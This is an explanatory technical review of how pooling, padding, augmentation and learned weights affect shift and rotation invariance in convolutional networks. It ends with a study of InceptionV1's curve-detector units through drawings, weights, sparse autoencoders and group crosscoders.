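Training with augmentation can remove differences between architectures in their robustness to shifts. Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, trained networks on CIFAR photographs centred in a larger plain frame, then tested them with the photographs moved by up to eight pixels in each direction. Without augmentation, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to 81.8% at the worst position, while the networks without convolutions had worst-case drops of up to 30–50%. With strong augmentation, which included shifts of at most four pixels, the ResNet-18 and CaiT, a variant of the ViT, both stayed accurate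 across the frame, with accuracies of 97.7% and 97.3% on centred images.

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, likewise found similar invariance to shifts and scaling in residual networks and ViTs, and attributed it mainly to the training data. Convolution therefore gives a clear advantage when training images are few and unvaried, but little of that advantage remains at the output among well-trained classifiers of equal accuracy.

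For the inner layers, it is still unclear whether the CNNs' early lead is real or comes from measures that match each channel separately. CKA would be a fairer test than SEIS because it allows channels to mix. Schlesinger and colleagues applied it to both CNNs and ViTs and found that augmentation raised the last layer's CKA on most tasks, but they had trained these networks themselves for that purpose. Applying CKA to large pretrained networks could show whether the lead is real.

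## How sampling, padding and training shape the response to transformations

The first section's proof that shifting an image shifts its feature map applies to convolutions with a stride of one, away from the edges of the image. An ordinary CNN downsamples its feature maps and pads them with zeros, and either step can break this rule. Training partly compensates, but researchers disagree about how much.

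### How pooling breaks the rule

Suppose a filter's response to a signal is [0,0,6,3,0,0]. Max pooling in pairs gives [0,6,0], whose mean is 2. If the signal shifts by one pixel, the response becomes [0,0,0,6,3,0]. The 6 and the 3 now fall into different pairs, so the pooled output is [0,6,3] and the mean rises to 3. After a shift of two pixels, the output is [0,0,6] and the mean is 2 again. ResNet-50 and many other networks compute their class scores from such means, so a one-pixel shift can alter the scores even though the convolution's output shifts exactly with the signal.

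*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) splits max pooling into two steps. The first replaces each value with the larger of itself and its right-hand neighbour, which turns [0,0,6,3,0,0] into [0,6,6,3,0,0]. This output still shifts with the input. The second step keeps every other value, which leaves 0, 6 and 0 for this input, but 0, 6 and 3 if the input is first shifted one place to the right. A strided convolution discards positions in the same way.

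Subsampling can make a network's response change when the image shifts, which is a case of aliasing. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, derive a condition under which this does not happen. If the discarded values could be recovered by interpolating between the kept ones, the sum over the kept positions is a fixed fraction of the sum over all positions, and shifts do not change it. By the sampling theorem, this requires at least two samples per cycle of the highest spatial frequency in the feature map. A unit that fires only when a part is exactly centred in its receptive field produces frequencies much higher than subsampling can preserve. With a stride of two, it might respond when the part is centred on an even pixel but not on an odd one.

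As the image shifts, the error repeats with a period equal to the combined stride, which is the product of the strides of the layers so far. Zhang measured this in a small VGG network on CIFAR-10, using circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. Before the first pooling step, the features moved exactly with the image. After that step, they did so only for even shifts, and each further pooling step doubled the period. Azulay and Weiss put the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2, a large ImageNet classifier, at 60, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 combinations of horizontal and vertical shift.

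### Labels that change with a one-pixel shift

To test how much this matters in practice, Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and counted how often the top label changed. In one test they shifted the square cropped from the photograph, much as in ordinary training. In another they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background 224 pixels wide and moved it by a pixel. The table gives the results for networks from two software libraries.

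| Network | Library | Label changed, ordinary crop | Label changed, small picture on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

The often-quoted figure of 30% comes from the small pictures, which are unlike anything in the training set. The rate for ordinary crops is lower but still striking, since a person can't see the difference between the two images. The probability of the leading class changed by about 3 to 9 percentage points on average, so the label changes were not all near ties. Strides alone cannot determine how stable a network is. The two versions of ResNet-50 have nominally the same architecture but different weights, and one changed its label more than twice as often as the other on ordinary crops.

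The instability grows with depth. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the features from intermediate layers, a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for later ones.

### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing in signal processing is to blur a signal before sampling it more coarsely. Earlier networks did this with average pooling, but max pooling usually gave better accuracy and replaced it. Zhang combined the two approaches by taking the maximum over each window, blurring the result, and then subsampling it.

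In the example, a blur with weights (1,2,1)/4 turns [0,6,6,3,0,0] into [1.5,4.5,5.25,3,0.75,0]. Keeping every other value gives [1.5,5.25,0.75]. After a one-pixel shift of the signal, the same procedure gives [0,4.5,3]. The values differ, as they should when the signal moves by half a step of the subsampled grid, but the mean is 2.5 both times.

On ImageNet, Zhang measured consistency, the share of cases in which a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted copies of a photograph. A wider blur, with weights in the ratio 1:4:6:4:1, raised ResNet-50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers, raised it by only 0.6 points. Although blurring removes information, it also raised ResNet-50's accuracy, from 76.2% to 77.0%. Accuracy rose in all nine ImageNet networks that Zhang modified, though only slightly in AlexNet.

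The blurred ResNet-50 also changed its label less often between successive frames of a slowly rotating or growing image. This fits the evidence from the Lie derivative that aliasing contributes to errors under rotation and scaling. Blurring slightly raised the rate of label changes under gradual brightening, from 3.0% to 3.2%.

Azulay and Weiss then tested blurred networks themselves. With small pictures on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps after the blur. If the next layer subtracts 5 from the blurred values and applies a ReLU, the first alignment, [1.5,5.25,0.75], becomes [0,0.25,0], while the second, [0,4.5,3], becomes all zeros, so the means differ again. Zhang had also left the first strided convolution of the ResNets unblurred to reduce computation, and some of the remaining error may come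 from that layer.

*Frequency Pooling* (2021) also notes that blurring reduces aliasing without making pooling exactly equivariant, and proposes a pooling step that it proves is exactly equivariant. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) achieves exact invariance without blurring by choosing the sampling grid based on the activations. In the example, the two possible grids give [0,6,0] and [6,3,0] for the first alignment, and [0,6,3] and [0,6,0] for the second. Keeping the grid with the larger activations gives a mean of 3 for both alignments. Tests of this method used circular shifts and circular padding. Shifting the frame of a real photograph removes part of the scene and brings in new content, so the label may change for reasons other than sampling.

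The most direct solution is to remove subsampling, so that the network keeps every position. Azulay and Weiss trained an AlexNet-like network this way on CIFAR-10. It was about as accurate as the ordinary version, at roughly 80%, and shifting an image never changed the predicted label, even when the image was a size the network had not seen in training. This approach would take too much computation for large images.

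### Averaging over positions

Like subsampling, the fully connected layers in older networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16 hinder shift invariance. They have a separate weight for every position in the last feature maps, so the class score can change even when the maps shift exactly with the input. Global average pooling removes this dependence on position by replacing each map with its mean.

Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tested this on VGG-16 in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*. They kept its trained convolutions and compared four ways of connecting them to the class scores, using shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction. To avoid black borders, they filled the space each shift opened up with repeated copies of the photograph. Their "relative loss" is the accuracy on centred photographs minus the accuracy on shifted ones.

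| Version | What the class scores depend on | Mean accuracy over all shifts | Mean relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Every position of the last maps | 64% | 0.09 |
| Multi | Averages from several depths | 63.6% | 0.05 |
| Final | Averages of the last maps | 66.4% | 0.06 |
| Flat | Every position, plus averages from several depths | 67% | 0.09 |

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 66.4% and a reduction in loss from 0.09 to 0.05, but these figures belong to different versions of the network. The accuracies can't be compared with results on all 1,000 ImageNet classes because they refer to a subset of 160, although the caption of the results table mentions only the ImageNet validation set. The Final version's parameter count confirms the size of the subset. This version has 512 averages, so each class needs 512 weights and a bias, and 513 × 160 equals the 82,080 trainable parameters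 that the paper reports.

The Flat version adds the averages but keeps the position-specific weights, and its loss stays at 0.09. Averaging therefore helps only when it replaces those weights.

It doesn't remove the error from pooling. In a small network tested on handwritten digits, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling width and fell in between, as the example with means of 2, 3 and 2 would suggest. They conclude that changing the architecture is better than data augmentation alone, but their ImageNet comparison includes no version with extra augmentation.

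### How padding reveals position

Most CNNs surround each feature map with zeros before a convolution so that the output is as large as the input. The zeros mark the edge of the image. For example, if a filter adds three neighbouring values and is applied to the uniform signal [1,1,1,1,1] with a zero at each end, the response is [2,3,3,3,2], so the ends differ from the middle. A second layer with the same filter and padding gives [5,8,9,8,5], where every position differs from its neighbours. Each layer carries the effect of the edge further inwards.

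In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether trained networks contain information about position. They froze the network and trained one small convolutional layer, without padding, to turn its features into an image that brightens steadily from left to right. A photograph's content gives almost no help with this task, and the layer reached a rank correlation of only 0.012 with the target image when it worked directly from the pixels. It reached 0.742 with features from VGG-16 and 0.933 with features from ResNet-152. When the input images were completely black, the correlations were 0.751 and 0.987, so the position information cannot have come from objects in the picture.

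In VGG-16 the correlation rose from 0.101 with features from the first block of layers to 0.657 with features from the fifth. This is consistent with the effect of the edge spreading inwards layer by layer. Later blocks also have more channels, but the fifth block gave a higher correlation than the fourth, which has the same number. Removing the padding from the trained VGG-16 lowered the correlation with all blocks combined from 0.742 to 0.381. A follow-up paper, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concludes that zero padding drives CNNs to encode position and that a lack of padding prevents it.

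*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that networks also use this information when it helps with a task. A single convolutional layer followed by global max pooling should not be able to detect position, but it learned to identify with perfect accuracy whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right. In a larger test, ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two corners when the scene was surrounded by a black border 128 pixels wide. No pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the effect can extend across the entire image.

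They then trained a small network on a task in which the pair of blocks' position in the image should not matter. Each image had a red and a green block side by side, and the class depended on which colour was on the left. But in the training images, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it.

| Treatment of the edges | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed arrangement |
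|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zeros, output the same size as the input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Image wrapped around | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Enough zeros for every weight to reach every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With the usual zero padding, the network had learned the position instead of the order of the colours. The last row, which Kayhan and van Gemert call full convolution, prevents this. In the first section's example, the maximum fell from 6 to 3 when the spike was at the far left. One extra zero in front of the signal brings it back to 6.

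In the first row, the network without padding depended on position most of all. This can be reconciled with the result of Islam and colleagues because the two experiments measure different things. Without padding, a uniform image gives a uniform feature map, so a small layer that processes one neighbourhood at a time has no information about where it is. But fewer filter positions cover an object near the edge, so the map may lack some of the object's features altogether, which affects the global maximum. Removing the padding therefore removes position information from the individual activations, but the pooled output still depends on position.

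Kayhan and van Gemert also combined full convolution with Zhang's blur in networks they trained from scratch on 200 ImageNet classes. The table shows how often the networks gave an image the same label under two diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels.

| Network | Ordinary | Full convolution | Blur | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.4% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 87.6% | 90.1% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
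| ResNet-50 | 90.2% | 91.4% | 91.7% | 92.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 90.8% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 92.9% |

In the two smaller networks, the combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains, so edges and subsampling seem to be largely independent sources of error.

Position can sometimes help a network identify objects, because skies tend to be at the top of photographs and sofas at the bottom. When Islam, Jia and Bruce trained VGG-16 from scratch to label every pixel of an image, it scored 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without, on a standard measure of overlap with the correct regions. Part of the gap may be due to the smaller feature maps that result from removing the padding.

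### What training does to individual channels

Convolution is not equivariant to rotation, so any regular response to rotation must come from training. Bruintjes and colleagues, whose comparison of CNNs and vision transformers appears in the previous section, also trained small networks under controlled conditions to see what produces such a response.

Their measure looks for a partner for each channel. For channel c, the score is

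max over c′ of corr(φ(gx)_c, g φ(x)_c′).

In words, it takes the channel's map for the transformed image, compares it with every channel's map for the original image after moving that map in the same way, and keeps the best match. If the network has a vertical edge filter and a horizontal one, each can find its partner in the other when the image turns by 90°. Allowing only c′ = c gives a score for invariance. (The printed formula for invariance does not move the map. But the test network that Bruintjes and colleagues built as a perfect example has filters that look the same from every side, and its maps turn with the image, so they must have moved the maps in practice.)

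They chose correlation because the more common cosine similarity depends on the average activation. The maps [1,0] and [0,1] have a cosine similarity of 0 and a correlation of −1. Adding 10 to every value leaves the patterns opposite and the correlation at −1, but raises the cosine similarity to 0.995. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the cosine scores for a 90° rotation had a correlation of 0.63 with the layers' average activation, compared with 0.11 for the scores based on correlation.

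The first experiment used handwritten digits without 0, 1, 6 and 8, which look too much like themselves or each other when rotated. One small CNN learned from upright digits. A second learned to predict the digit regardless of which of four orientations it was in, and a third learned to predict both the digit and its orientation. The three networks had about the same rotation equivariance until their last layers, and in the early and middle layers equivariance was much higher than invariance. All three, even the one trained only on upright digits, had evidently learned rotated copies of the same filter in different channels, which Cohen and Welling had described as possible but not guaranteed.

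For shifts, the choice of augmentation did affect equivariance in the middle layers. Training a CIFAR-10 ResNet with random crops or RandAugment, which applies a random mixture of transformations, raised equivariance in the middle and late layers. This agrees with the results from SEIS. Mirroring had no clear effect, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered equivariance in the middle layers. The invariance and equivariance scores for shifts were the same, so channels did not exchange roles when the image moved.

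The inner layers of wider networks were less equivariant to shifts, although networks of all widths ended with about the same invariance. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that a small network has to use its channels efficiently, which favours features that work at every position. The result is more convincing because their measure is biased towards wide layers, which offer more candidates for the best match and should score higher by chance alone.

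The evidence for a link with accuracy is much weaker. Ranking six ImageNet models by translation equivariance in the final layer gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and there was some correlation in the early and middle layers. Rotation equivariance before the final pooling showed little relation to accuracy. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and the study calculated many such correlations. Two of the six models, EfficientNet-B6 and B7, are also closely related. Bruintjes and colleagues claim only "some evidence" of a benefit.

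### Learning invariance from data

If convolution already took care of shifts, training on shifted photographs should add little. Bouchacourt and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different kinds of augmentation, and it added a great deal:

| Augmentation | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Random size, always centred | 67.8% |
| Random shifts of up to 30% | 69.1% |
| Random crops of varying size and position (the standard method) | 70.1% |

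Shifts alone gave most of the benefit of the standard method. The gain in accuracy may not come from invariance, because augmentation also makes it harder for a network to memorise its training images.

Bouchacourt and colleagues therefore also measured invariance directly, by comparing the distance between the features of an image and those of its transformed copy with the distance between the features of unrelated images. Training increased invariance to shifts and to changes in appearance such as brightness, even without augmentation. Photographs already show objects in many places and kinds of light, so a network can learn some tolerance from them. Standard augmentation increased invariance to shifts only slightly further. Training reduced invariance to rotation and shear. An untrained ResNet-18 was equivariant to shifts but not invariant to them, as the theory of convolution predicts.

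To test whether the learned invariances match the variation in the photographs, the researchers transformed one of two images from the same class and checked whether its features moved closer to the other's. Of the transformations that worked best for each class, 78% changed appearance and 22% changed geometry. Rotation worked best for fabrics such as velvet and wool, which have no natural upright position. Training had increased invariance to the same transformations that brought images of a class together. These two results are not fully independent, because the comparison used features from a network trained on the same photographs.

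They found vision transformers slightly more invariant to shifts than ResNet-18. This is weak evidence about architecture, because the transformer was also more accurate (80% versus 70%). They also used cosine distance, which has the weakness Bruintjes and colleagues describe, although dividing by the distance between unrelated images should partly correct this.

*Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) had already found that augmentation mattered more than architecture on shifted handwritten digits. But neither study shows whether translation invariance learned on some objects extends to new ones.

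In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) taught networks to recognise ten classes of small objects that always appeared at the left of a black canvas, then tested them with the same objects across the whole canvas. Of the seven networks trained from random weights, only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the datasets, while AlexNet and VGG-16 did no better than guessing. After pretraining on ImageNet, all seven recognised the objects at new positions more often, even though the objects were handwritten characters, clothes or computer-generated shapes.

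Even without ImageNet training, networks first trained on a simple set of objects shown all over the canvas could often recognise new objects at positions where those objects had not appeared in training. This worked best when the first set was more complex than the second. Training on ten fixed pictures of objects carried over poorly to anything else.

Some architectural changes also made a large difference. With global average pooling, VGG-16 reached 98% without pretraining. ResNet-50 still failed, although it has global average pooling as standard. Its accuracy across the canvas formed a checkerboard, a pattern that other researchers have traced to strides. Blurring and full convolution improved VGG-16 only slightly, much less than pretraining on ImageNet did.

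A network can lose its learned ability to recognise objects at different positions. Biscione and Bowers trained networks to at least 95% accuracy on objects all over the canvas, then continued the training with the same objects at one position. For one set of computer-generated objects, accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.6%.

### Built-in against learned invariance

Azulay and Weiss are more sceptical about learning, arguing that augmentation teaches a network to ignore shifts only in images like those it trained on. Photographers usually centre their subject and show it at a certain size. Almost all of ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are centred close-ups of the face. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each of 1,000 test photographs was by comparing its features with those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed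 the predicted label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. Blurred networks did better, but the shift still changed the label of atypical photographs up to 20% of the time.

As with the Lie derivative, confidence may explain part of this effect, because networks usually label typical photographs more confidently. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence also predicted the stability of the others, but less well than typicality did.

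Biscione and Bowers seem to show the opposite, that invariance carries over to unfamiliar objects. But they measured accuracy among ten easily distinguished classes after large shifts, while Azulay and Weiss counted every change in the predicted class among 1,000 classes, many of them similar breeds or tools. A network could easily pass the first test and fail the second. Training seems to provide a rough tolerance that extends to new objects, but leaves small errors that matter when two classes are similar.

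The most direct comparison comes from Zhang's experiments with a VGG network on CIFAR-10, with and without shifted training images and with and without a blur seven values wide:

| Training images | Blur | Accuracy, unshifted | Accuracy, shifted | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | No | 91.6% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| Unshifted | Yes | 93.0% | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| Shifted | No | 93.4% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
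| Shifted | Yes | 93.2% | 93.2% | 98.8% |

Blurring made labels more consistent than augmentation did, and labels were most consistent with both. Accuracy on shifted images, however, was highest with augmentation alone. Consistency is an incomplete goal because a network that always gives the same wrong label is perfectly consistent. The test used circular shifts, which suit blurring because no part of the image is lost.

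Zhang also trained the weights of the blur. Accuracy held steady, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% with a blur five values wide. Training optimises only for correct labels on the training images, so it can undo an invariance that the architecture would otherwise provide.

The amount of training data affects which approach helps. In Kayhan and van Gemert's experiments, full convolution raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% with 50 photographs per ImageNet class, but made little difference with all of ImageNet. Gunasekar's results in the previous section follow the same pattern.

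For shifts, the architecture can provide a precision that augmentation has not matched, for unusual images as well as typical ones. For lighting, colour and most rotations, an ordinary CNN has no comparable built-in mechanism and depends on its training data. But Azulay and Weiss warn that forcing a network to treat every position alike may lower its accuracy on photographs whose composition is a clue to what they show.

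## Curve detectors, one family of units studied with both methods

Ten channels of InceptionV1 that respond to curves are among the most closely studied units in CNNs. InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, the 2014 classifier that Borowski and colleagues used in their forced-choice experiments. A team based mainly at the AI company OpenAI published the work in the online journal Distill, as part of a project called Circuits that tried to explain the network unit by unit. The team used generated images, photographs, drawn and rotated inputs, and the network's weights, so readers can check each kind of evidence against the others.

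The ten channels are in an early layer called mixed3b, or 3b for short. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that they respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and that each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

### From generated images to photographs

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) began with activation maximisation. Every image they generated for these units showed curves, even when the objective included a diversity term. The curves had contrasting colours on either side and short lines sticking out at right angles. Nobody has settled why the short lines appear. They might reflect wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, or they might be a side effect of how the network builds the units.

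The researchers sampled photographs at every level of activation to see how one of the units, 3b:379, behaves below its maximum. The unit's value before the ReLU averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases.

| Value before the ReLU | Typical content |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like those in the generated images |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly misaligned or otherwise imperfect |
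| Near zero | Straight lines, no arcs, or curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° off |

Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of these images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without a curve. The labels matched the activation levels well. But strong activations are so rare that, across ImageNet, most images that would count as curves excite the unit weakly or not at all.

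The team therefore weighted each case by its activation. If a unit outputs 100 for one image and 5 for each of ten others, the first image supplies 100 of the total 150. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of the output of 3b:379. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that make the unit misfire.

To look for curves the labeller had missed, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379 and generated images from the results. Many of these images showed faint curves, and they suggest the unit may detect curves better than a person does. However, the previous-layer units with the largest weights are mostly line and curve detectors, so an image built from them would tend to contain curves whatever the photograph showed.

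### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly are of clocks, so they can't show on their own whether it detects clocks or curves. To separate the two, the researchers drew curves of many orientations and radii and recorded the unit's activation for each, which gives a tuning curve for orientation or radius. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average for photographs. Changing the colour of a curve or filling it in made little difference.

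The unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii. It also responded partially to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, but only in a narrow band of orientations. Drawings of corners activated it when one side ran along its preferred curve, and most strongly when both sides roughly fitted. The response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. The strength of the response therefore depends on how closely a shape matches the preferred curve, with no sharp boundary between curves and other shapes.

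For the rotation test, researchers took photographs that excited one unit, rotated them gradually and recorded the activations of the whole family. Each unit's activation rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's activation faded, the next unit's increased. Measuring the units one at a time shows clearly that they are not invariant to rotation, but this regular progression is visible only when one looks at the whole family together.

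The drawings also revealed two problems with this account. Barely visible changes in orientation or radius could alter the activation by several standard deviations, so the bell shape only roughly predicts the activation for any particular image. Although *Curve Detectors* describes the ten units as spanning all orientations, its circular plot of their responses has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other units in the layer, which respond to curves in two different orientations, partly fill these gaps.

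Testing units with drawn shapes comes from neuroscience. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* used shapes designed for recordings from visual area V4 and found that a model of how V4 cells respond to curved outlines also described some of a network's units well.

### Reading the weights

The connection between an early curve unit in layer 3a and a full curve unit in 3b is a 5 × 5 grid of weights. If the two units prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc, and the 3b unit is excited when the 3a unit detects a short piece of curve anywhere along it. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. The arc rotates from one 3b unit to the next, following each unit's preferred orientation.

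The negative weights probably also explain why the curve units in 3a respond weakly to curves turned by 180° and those in 3b do not.

In his Alignment Newsletter summary of the project, Rohin Shah describes how filters for simple striped patterns feed rudimentary line detectors, which feed units for lines and early curves, which feed the full curve units. This sequence takes about 50,000 parameters. But the units at each stage are largely rotated copies of one another, which Shah estimates cuts what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters.

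This account simplifies the network in two ways. *Zoom In* acknowledges that the researchers do not understand the role of many small weights. The 5 × 5 grids also leave out the ReLU that follows a channel-compressing 1 × 1 convolution, because the researchers multiplied the weights from before and after it directly.

To test their understanding, the researchers built replacement curve detectors, setting every weight by hand instead of training them. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that these artificial units responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. The test is demanding because a mistaken account of the algorithm would be unlikely to produce working units. According to Shah, however, the artificial units did not handle varied colours and textures as the originals do. The simple account explains how the network detects curves in plain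 drawings, but only part of how it detects them in photographs.

### A quarter turn swaps the channels

Four curve units with preferred orientations of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° show how a family can be equivariant. Suppose a curve at 0° gives the activations (9, 2, 0, 2). After a quarter turn of the image, they are (2, 9, 2, 0). Every unit's activation has changed, but the four values have only shifted cyclically by one place. In the notation of the first section, M_g is a permutation, and applying it four times restores the original order. The sum, 13, and the maximum, 9, are invariant.

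The symmetry in the weights passes this property on to the next layer. Let each later unit add the early unit of its own orientation, subtract the opposite one and apply a ReLU. The first pattern gives (9, 0, 0, 0) and the second gives (0, 9, 0, 0), so the later units also swap places, and their response is more selective. (In the real network, the spatial arrangement of the weights has to turn as well.) Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write the general rule as

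W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where T replaces each unit with its transformed counterpart. The weight between two units then depends only on how they are related. Some network designs impose this rule. InceptionV1 learned to follow it approximately.

It learned other kinds of copies too:

- **Rotation.** Line detectors repeat after 180° and some hatched-texture detectors after 90°, while curve detectors need the full 360°.
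- **Scale.** Circle detectors come in many sizes, usually with the larger ones in later layers.
- **Colour.** Some units detect one hue surrounded by its opposite, and other units do the same for different hues.
- **Reflection.** In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs, such as left- and right-facing dog snouts, become common.

Later units can combine such copies into an invariant response. In one circuit, separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads and inhibit each other, and a later unit responds to either orientation. Curve units of different orientations similarly combine into circle detectors, which are unaffected by rotation.

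Olah and colleagues also checked whether a network designed to be equivariant would learn the same features. They forced half the units of an Inception-like network to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. The network developed recognisable counterparts of the curve, boundary and fur detectors, which they count as a successful prediction. However, its accuracy was very poor, which they attribute to a lack of tuning.

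The permutation is exact only in the ideal case. Ten evenly spaced units would be 36° apart, so a quarter turn would move each preferred orientation midway between two units. The real ten are not evenly spaced, and their weights are not perfect copies. The four curve units in the published example were chosen for their even spacing and clean weights. Bruintjes and colleagues' automatic search for partner channels avoids that kind of selection and supports the same conclusion, though in small networks trained on digits.

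### The missing orientations

The gaps in the circular plot might mean that the network cannot represent curves at those angles, or that it represents them with combinations of channels. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such combinations with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features. For the part of 3b that contains the curve units, the list had eight features per channel.

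Using the same kind of drawn curves, Gorton found features that closely matched the known curve units and others that responded to orientations between those the known units cover. One of the units that respond to two orientations split mainly into a left-curve feature, a right-curve feature and a remaining double-curve feature. When Gorton trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties, the double-curve feature weakened and the other two grew. This suggests that the double-curve feature was a flaw in the first decomposition. Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents examples instead of a systematic survey.

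An autoencoder can find a curve detector that doesn't correspond to any single channel. Suppose a layer has one curve channel for 0° and one for 90°, and a curve at 45° activates both at 0.7. With one feature per channel, the autoencoder represents this curve with two values that add up to 1.4. A feature that points halfway between the channels represents it with a single value of about 1, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The same reasoning applies to a feature at 22.5°, and to more angles in between, as long as the autoencoder has unused features. The new features therefore show that the activations distinguish curves at intermediate angles, but the number of separate "detectors" depends partly on the size of the autoencoder.

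In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) take this objection further. Their method also describes activations with a few active features at a time, but each feature is a block of several directions, and the penalty applies to whole blocks. One block of 16 directions stayed active for curves at every orientation, and its output traced a closed loop as a drawn curve turned through 360°.

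They split this loop into Fourier components, which repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% in total. The first distinguishes all directions, the second is the same for curves 180° apart, and the third is the same for curves 120° apart. If the component that repeats ω times traces a circle, turning the curve by an angle α moves its point around that circle by ωα. For example, a quarter turn moves the three points by 90°, 180° and 270°. This gives an equivariant rule for turns of any size, whereas swapping channels works only for turns that carry one preferred orientation onto another.

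Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve features are an artefact of sparse autoencoders, and that the original units read from one continuous structure. The loop is also consistent with the older description, because evenly spaced units with smooth, bell-shaped tuning would trace a similar loop, with most of its variance in the slowest components. Choosing between the two descriptions would require knowing which better explains how the next layer uses the curves.

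### Finding families automatically

The Circuits team found families of rotated units largely by looking through the units themselves. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated the search in 3b. The method takes the activations at one point of an image and learns features that predict the activations at the corresponding point in 32 versions of the image. These versions cover 16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip. Each feature has 32 blocks of weights, one per version. Rotating a feature only reorders its blocks, so a program can test whether one feature is a rotated copy of another.

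Comparing the blocks within a feature shows its symmetry. The blocks of a curve feature matched again only after a 360° rotation, and those of a line feature after 180°, as earlier work had found by hand. On a two-dimensional map, the features also formed clearer families than those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, partly because the new method's map treated rotated copies as similar and the autoencoder's map did not.

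### How far the case extends

The researchers expected the original study to take a week, but it took months. They say they understood the basics at first glance and spent the extra time on detail. They did the hand labelling for only one of the ten units.

The units are also unusually easy to study, because curves are easy to draw and 3b is close enough to the pixels for researchers to follow every connection back. In tests with drawn curves, unit 4a:406, one layer later, looks like a detector for upward curves with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so drawn curves alone would have misled researchers about what it detects.

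Weights are harder to interpret when units have several meanings. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight covers 25 pairings. In a later layer of InceptionV1, one unit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports features spread across layers, and still lists an overall account of the network as future work.

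*Zoom In* shows curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet as well as in InceptionV1. But it calls the evidence that different networks learn the same features anecdotal, because the team had not compared networks systematically.
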